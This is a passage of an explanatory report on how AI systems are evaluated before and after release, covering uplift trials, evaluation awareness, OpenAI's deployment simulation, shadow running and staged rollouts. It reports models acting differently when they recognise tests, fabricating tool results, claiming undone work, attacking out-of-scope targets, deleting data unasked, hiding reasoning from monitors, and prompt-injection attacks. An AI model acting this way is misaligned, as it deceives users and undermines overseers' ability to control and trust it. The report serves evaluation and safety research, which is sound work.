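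A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold even a few of the tasks where it saves the most time. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no saving.

Neither trial tested the agent alone or included newcomers to programming. METR's merge studies are the closest substitute for an agent-only group because they examined code that no person had revised, but they used different tasks. The 2025 slowdown might therefore mean that the AI was poor at this work, or that experts spent more time checking its output than it saved them.

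In a smaller study of ordinary research tasks, the agent did most of the work. Nadgir and colleagues had five members of their own team, all trained in data science, try to reproduce results from 20 published papers, using Codex running GPT-5.4 in half of the attempts. Attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long as those with it. That probably understates the time saved, because five of the 25 unassisted attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the person only started the agent.

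Those 19 attempts come close to an agent-alone group, and they suggest that the time saved came more from handing the work to the agent than from working together. A solo test would have gone wrong in the other six, and in one of them the agent made major errors before its user redirected it. The study measured speed but could not verify the answers, so it doesn't show whether the faster reproductions were correct.

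### Experts against models in TasteVal

Some capability thresholds concern AI systems that could speed up AI research, and for these the relevant person is an expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human researchers at choosing machine-learning experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Both the people and the models described each experiment to the same coding agent instead of writing code themselves, and the agent ran it and reported back. Each attempt at any of the eight tasks could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

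Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, reaching the same score with less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but the model is more efficient across the whole range. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, mostly because of the experts' salaries.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not include a group of experts who could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That makes sense for measuring the model, but researchers at AI companies now use AI for this work. The 2.3 figure therefore compares a model with an expert's unaided judgement and does not measure uplift.

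Some evidence suggests that an expert could still improve an agent's work. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. An expert who added this check might correct many of the model's errors, but might also overrule good ideas, and nobody has measured either effect.

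The tasks also had a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by half or more. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never tried this harder version.

None of the studies that compare people with and without AI, or people with models, has all five groups:

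| Study | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (laboratory biology) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (biology on a screen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aguirre and colleagues (cyberattacks) | Yes | Yes | Technical users only | Technical users only | Later, with newer models |
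| Becker and colleagues (software) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nadgir and colleagues (reproducing research) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not separately |
| Jaffe and Sherburn (AI research) | No | No | Yes, with an AI coder | No | Yes |

### Slow, expensive and soon out of date

The 153 people in the biology trial were each asked for up to 156 hours, nearly 24,000 hours in all, and the trial still could not detect a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the number to about 680 in each group. Most studies are far smaller. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies and found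 a median of 110 participants. Three of the studies were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

Newer models replace the one being tested before a study this long ends. If the researchers let participants switch to new releases midway, as happened in the biology trial, the result is an average over several models. If they freeze the version, the result describes a model that people may have stopped using. Analysis adds more months in either case. Results came out six months after the last session in the biology trial and four months after the last session in the RAND study.

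It is also getting harder to find people for the group without AI. Search engines now show AI answers, which researchers have to block, and METR's developers had come to depend on AI tools. Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, thought people in a safety study should have some AI training or experience. The biology trial gave everyone four hours of training, and many still used the models poorly.

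*Principles and Guidelines* points out that many capability thresholds describe an increase in what people can do without specifying whether those people already have AI. If each new model is compared only with the previous one, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Five releases that each raised a novice's chance of success by 30% would together multiply it by 3.7, even though each release alone might not count as material uplift. An assessor can detect the total increase by using a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, alongside the more realistic one in which people already have AI.

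*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, recommends closely describing how AI changes what people do instead of running statistical tests, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single yes or no. Such a description is more informative than an underpowered trial reported as "no effect". But a developer about to release a model faces a yes-or-no decision, and describing a handful of volunteers cannot show how often thousands of users would succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government safety institutes coordinate shared infrastructure to make uplift studies routine, which would reduce the cost of the studies more than it would speed them up.

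### What assessors use in the meantime

Before a release, developers usually test the agent alone and have a few experts work with it. Amazon did this for cyberattacks in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), combining automated benchmarks with studies in which specialists used the model. Such studies show reasonably well what a skilled attacker could do with the model. But without a comparison group of specialists working without it, they can't show how much of the specialists' success was due to the model.

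For digital tasks, testing the agent alone first can save a lot of money. If it succeeds after a plain request, as in RAND's rerun, a novice can probably succeed with it too, so a long trial with novices would add little. If it fails, the next group to test is experts using the agent, since they are the most likely to fix what went wrong. This shortcut doesn't work for physical tasks, because a person has to do the laboratory work.

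Assessors often resort to surveys to measure productivity. In May, METR (2026) found that people's median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

Records of finished work don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the total output of a researcher at Anthropic. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and other METR staff disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public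 Codex project would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of their days.

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must account for some of that output. How much is harder to determine, because these records have no comparison group and developers may now take on changes they would not have written by hand. The records also cover only people who work in the open or whose employer publishes figures. No comparable records exist for criminals, so assessors studying misuse still depend on trials, tests of agents working alone, and what investigators find after an attack.

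## Replaying past use to predict behavior before release

Developers also have records of people's past conversations with their models. In June 2026, OpenAI described how it uses these records to predict how often a new model will misbehave. It has the new model answer old conversations and counts the bad replies.

These predictions are about propensity, which is hard to measure with invented test situations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. If a model behaves differently in those tests than in real use, the comparison may be wrong. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes such differences more likely.

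### How often models recognize a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. It matters much more for claims about what a model tends to do than for evidence that the model has a skill. A model that doesn't take a forbidden shortcut might be honest, or it might have guessed that someone was checking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. In one of the tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehavior combined with so much awareness were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

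Anthropic measures evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with Apollo's, which count only what a model writes in its reasoning. Apollo's method probably undercounts awareness, since Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put its awareness into words. According to cheema, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't adjust the other results for it.

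Removing examples of evaluation awareness from the training data may not keep it from increasing. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers filtered out every training example that showed awareness, yet the model's awareness still rose during a short training run.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their success rates substantially, in one direction when the description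 was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. An agent might, for example, push past a warning because it thinks the test is about persistence.

This may also explain why adding one line sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's experiment, since the line included the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

AISI faced the same ambiguity when it gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not say whether internet use was allowed, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. With an explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the test overstates the danger. Assessors therefore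 can't correct for awareness just by discounting every good result.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, avoids most of the clues that give a test away, because real users wrote the messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
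2. Have the new model write the next reply, in place of the one the old model gave.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Count each tracked behavior using a fixed set of instructions for a grading model. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same instructions to grade real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

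To check whether the replays looked like tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labeled 99 to 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Of the 20 behaviors it tracked, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as extremist propaganda, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

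### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. Six weeks later, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, they registered new predictions from an improved simulation. Both sets were therefore blind, but the second did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

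OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate of a behavior is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as large. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied:

| Behavior (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in real use |
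|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicated was false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method, because false statements about tools more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. But a developer who relied on the forecasts in the last two rows would have expected misbehavior to fall, when it actually rose. The calculator forecast was 21 times too low.

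In OpenAI's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common 92% of the time (12 of 13 predictions). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time (7 of 13). The predictions cover three releases and include only kinds of harmful content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

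The two methods' predictions differed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these were about extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no violations from either model and so could not predict a direction. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind predictions, each method was right in seven of nine cases.

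A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation came closer than this assumption to GPT-5.4's real rate on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its overall score was no better. It came closer on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which OpenAI considers the most important. However, nobody knows before release which behaviors will change that much, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on them.

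The simulation can also reveal behaviors that nobody thought to test for. The calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't match the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The messages were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from real use came from the simulation. The total error is the product of two ratios:

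forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in the new replay) × (rate in the new replay / real rate).

The first ratio measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's older conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic simulation. These effects can partly cancel out. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for the calculator trick.

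OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. The researchers suspect that much of the problem came from generating the replays with software that differed from the live product's, and they have since fixed the mismatch.

Recent conversations may help with the other error. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the product.

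### Replaying an agent's work

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations because a new agent may run a command that the old one never tried, and the record contains no result for it. Running the command on live systems could cause the damage that assessors want to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' results. To test this, the researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent running GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and, in read-only form, some network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code instead of simulating their results.

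A third model then compared the real ending of each session with the simulated one and picked which was real. Simulated endings passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehavior were just about within the margin of error of the real rates.

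By September, OpenAI was using the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra had 53% fewer flagged runs, but with so few cases the true reduction could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, however.

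Evaluation awareness also returned, with Astra's reasoning showing signs of it in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for the real ones 42.6% of the time, so they were somewhat easier to spot than the simulated runs in the earlier test. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check doesn't account for awareness that the models didn't put into words.

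The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. This is a bigger concern for subtle deception than for openly destructive actions, which a monitor can usually recognize without reading the reasoning.

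### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Deployment simulation is well suited to questions about everyday reliability because it measures behavior on the kinds of requests people actually send, and many of the behaviors it tracks make an assistant hard to rely on. At GPT-5.4's real rate, an office making 1,000 requests a week could expect two or three replies in which the model claimed to have done work it had not done. An estimate based on the forecast would have been nearly the same.

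That calculation assumes that the office's requests resemble the ones in the sample. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, use through other companies' software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to learn from their data. Old conversations also predict behavior less well when a new model is much more capable than the last, because people start giving it different work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its employees' coding sessions are mainly evidence about use inside the company, since outside customers use agents differently.

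The simulation normally produces only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up over many turns as the user and the model react to each other. However, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. A single reply also can't show whether the model would do the same thing if asked again.

Replaying past use can't measure behaviors that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a behavior at that rate would occur about 500 times a day. That may be tolerable if the behavior is a rude reply, but not if it is help with a weapon.

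Developers would learn little about a determined attacker from even a much larger sample. Suppose one conversation in a million comes from someone seriously trying to build a weapon. A replay of 200,000 conversations would have about an 82% chance of including no such conversation. If it did include one, the new model would respond to a message written to get past the old model's defenses. A real attacker would read the new model's refusal, reword the request and try again, perhaps for weeks.

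Tests with repeated attacks come closer to that situation. The security company Gray Swan tried to hijack GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in material the agent would read. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test shows how well the model resists attacks, but not how often people will attempt them. OpenAI accordingly describes deployment simulation as an addition to adversarial testing, not a replacement.

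### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only developers have the private conversations that make the forecasts accurate. To see whether outside auditors could forecast behavior without them, the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on the responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given behavior, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. For dishonesty and similar behaviors, predictions were off by an average factor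 of 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader and 2.5 when it wasn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of the WildChat predictions for five OpenAI models were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is surprisingly good given how old the conversations are and how short most of them are. About two thirds of those sampled contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% are only a greeting. An auditor could use predictions this rough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a model meets a precise limit.

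Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies, which can't see each other's private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

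Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this. Everyday conversations may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday failures. The judge may also have favored OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

WildChat is least useful for predicting how agents behave. On the six behaviors most related to agent work, such as lying about tools, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as on the others. Sheahan and Carroll checked WildChat against private data, and they want developers to help build public collections of longer conversations in which models use tools and to check those the same way.

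## Shadow running and staged rollout

A replay shows how a new model would have answered past users. In shadow running, the agent works on live cases, but its output has no effect. People or existing software still make every decision, and evaluators compare the agent's decisions with theirs. In a staged rollout, the output does take effect, at first for a few users or with few permissions, and the operator adds users or permissions only while the results stay good.

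*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow running, a limited rollout and finally full deployment, once the operator has tested its monitoring and its way of going back. A company might introduce an agent that handles refunds like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks its work | What stops it or sends it back |
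|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Read requests and record a decision | Evaluators compare it with the decision of a clerk who hasn't seen it | Any decision to pay the wrong customer |
| Approval | Prepare refunds | A clerk approves each one before payment | Clerks reject more than 2% in a week |
| Limited autonomy | Pay up to $50 to a tenth of customers | Staff check every payment the next day | Two wrong payments in a week |
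| Wide use | Pay up to $500 to any customer | Staff check a random tenth of payments | Errors above a set rate, or any payment over $500 |

The company should choose the limits in the last column before it starts, because a team that wants to launch can usually find a reason why a particular failure doesn't count. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends setting stopping criteria before a limited rollout. The first users are often the developer's own staff, which creates other risks.

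### How much a clean run proves

If an agent fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 3/n limit, at 95% confidence, is the failure rate that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 uses a day, that would be 100 failures a day. The agent may be far better than this, but 300 trials aren't enough to rule out a 1% rate. To lower the limit to one failure a day at the same volume, the company would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

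Most agents with a low but troublesome failure rate will also pass a short stage. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and would then fail about ten times a day. If it fails once in the 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones and that the agent stays the same, so a company that updates the model halfway through should, strictly speaking, start counting again.

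### Shadow runs in practice

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a fault that shadow running found after offline tests had missed it. The fault was in a monitor that checks a working agent's output for signs of fabrication, such as repeated boilerplate. The monitor had raised no false alarms on four sound cases offline, but on its first day in shadow it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeat for good reason. In live use, this false alarm would have recurred every day and buried real ones. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm.

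Four clean tests are compatible with a false alarm rate of more than 50%, so the result was not very surprising. The 26 quiet days are still compatible with a false alarm on about one day in nine. They also don't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication, because a monitor that never fires would have the same record. The evidence that it would catch one came from six offline tests, all of which it passed.

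Hospitals have used shadow running more widely, though mostly for prediction models rather than agents. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run covering 1,052 admissions over six months. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field, cites a 2026 finding that silent trials have neither consistent terms nor formal guidance.

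A hospital study of a medical chatbot combined shadow running with a supervised first stage. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview 100 patients in Boston before their urgent care appointments. A doctor watched every conversation live. The doctors were told to interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the AI upset the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop, but none of them had to.

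AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for each patient, which the researchers hid from the patient and the treating doctor. Evaluators graded AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The diagnoses are harder to compare because the doctors had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before seeing each patient.

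By the 3/n rule, the interruption rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 conversations without one. The clinic has about 40,000 patients, so one conversation with each could mean up to 1,200 interruptions. That limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints, people with more than one main complaint, and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. Many of these people would later use such a system, and some would be harder to help.

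### What an agent in shadow never has to face

Evaluators can't see what shadow output would have led to, because nobody acts on it. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices with those of doctors for 493 past hospital admissions. The model's choices fit a set of prescribing rules better than the doctors' did. But no patient was treated based on the model's choices, so the study makes no claim about benefit or harm.

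Predictions are easier to check, because evaluators can wait and see whether they come true. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while officials kept distributing rental assistance as usual. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. That measured the model's accuracy, but not whether rental assistance would have kept those people housed, which the researchers planned to test in a randomized trial. The existing process reached few of the people on the list, so some of those the model correctly identified probably went without help during the shadow run.

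Shadow running has the same problem with agents as replay does. If nobody sends an agent's email to a supplier, the agent gets no reply to work with. Evaluators can simulate the reply, as OpenAI does in its replays, or judge each decision separately, but then they learn little about how the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

A shadow run also can't show how staff react to the output, because they don't see it. In the chest X-ray study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the researchers hid the AI system's output from radiologists. This kept them from trusting it too much, but it also meant the run couldn't measure how often they would if they saw it. Researchers can measure that only in a stage where people use the output.

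### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is introducing a medical agent in stages. The agent, made by Doctronic, interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for the state's pilot of an agent that renews prescriptions. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the agent issues them. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot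 immediately, but it refused because doctors were still approving every renewal.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, since no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

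If the remaining 3% held in wider use, neither doctor would support 300 of every 10,000 recommended renewals. In many of these cases, the doctors would want more information rather than see a clear mistake. In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of AI Policy recorded no serious safety incidents and no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

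The doctors thought 31% of the agent's refusals to renew were too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That might make the agent more useful, but the first-phase results came from the more cautious version.

Accounts differ on how many cases the first phase requires. Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals in each category of medication, while Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports 250 patients, followed by 1,000 whose cases doctors review afterwards. The difference matters because 250 error-free renewals in one category would mean its error rate is probably below 1.2%, while 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug.

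Sampling in the last phase will also miss rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and a random check of 10% would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

### Waymo goes back a stage

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened freeways to passengers in only five of the 13 areas where it operates: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

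Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents in May had already led to one restriction and corrective steps, which evidently didn't solve the problem. The new restriction stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

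Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It went back a stage instead of shutting down. Its city service continued, and so did tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo's service is easier to pull back than most AI products because the company runs every car itself and the state controls its permit.

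The case also shows why an operator's definition of a trial matters. If a car meets a construction closure on one freeway trip in 10,000, then 300,000 trips would include only about 30 closures. Even if the cars handled all 30 correctly, their true failure rate at closures could still be as high as 10%, although 300,000 trips look like overwhelming evidence. A company that returns to the road after a fix needs to count closures rather than trips, and it may have to stage them on a test track to get enough.

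### Approved users are not the attackers

Staged rollout is a good way to test everyday reliability because early users want roughly what later users will want. They run into ordinary failures and report many of them, which gives the operator a failure rate to compare with its limit. This only partly corrects for misleading benchmark results, but it can expose an agent's failures while few people rely on it.

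When a model may have dangerous capabilities, the developer chooses early users because they are unlikely to misuse it. Fifty well-vetted organisations would probably report no attacks whether the model was harmless or extremely dangerous, so their clean record is almost no evidence of safety. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because none of the n trials involved an attacker.

The two best-known restricted releases of 2026 were for cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

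*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get a version that refuses less often when they analyze malware or test a software fix, though it still blocks work such as stealing credentials. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also allows authorized attacks on live systems to test their defenses. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. These levels depend mostly on evidence about the user, whereas an ordinary rollout widens permissions as evidence about the agent accumulates.

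Approved users can still reveal that a model is more dangerous than tests suggested. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Anthropic separately used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Of the 1,752 apparently serious flaws that people then checked, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. These results are strong evidence that the model can find flaws in real software, but if the partners had found few, that would have been weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that a model's failure on a test is.

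Some abilities may be discovered only after wide release. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a way to get a dangerous result from a model. With 1,000 early users, there is about a 1% chance that anyone finds it, but with ten million users, about 100 people would. Project Naptime's scaffold likewise came after GPT-4 Turbo was public.

Weaknesses in safeguards can also surface late. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. On 12 June 2026, within days of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not check nationality in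 real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Whoever was right about the severity, Anthropic could withdraw the models because they ran on servers it controlled, though this would not have undone an attack someone had already carried out with them. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could not have withdrawn the copies people had downloaded. A developer can offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights, but it can't reverse publication.

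### Buying time for defenders

Restricted access can be worthwhile even if it doesn't measure the danger, because it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get a comparable model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who later gets an equally capable model can't use those flaws against anyone who has updated Firefox.

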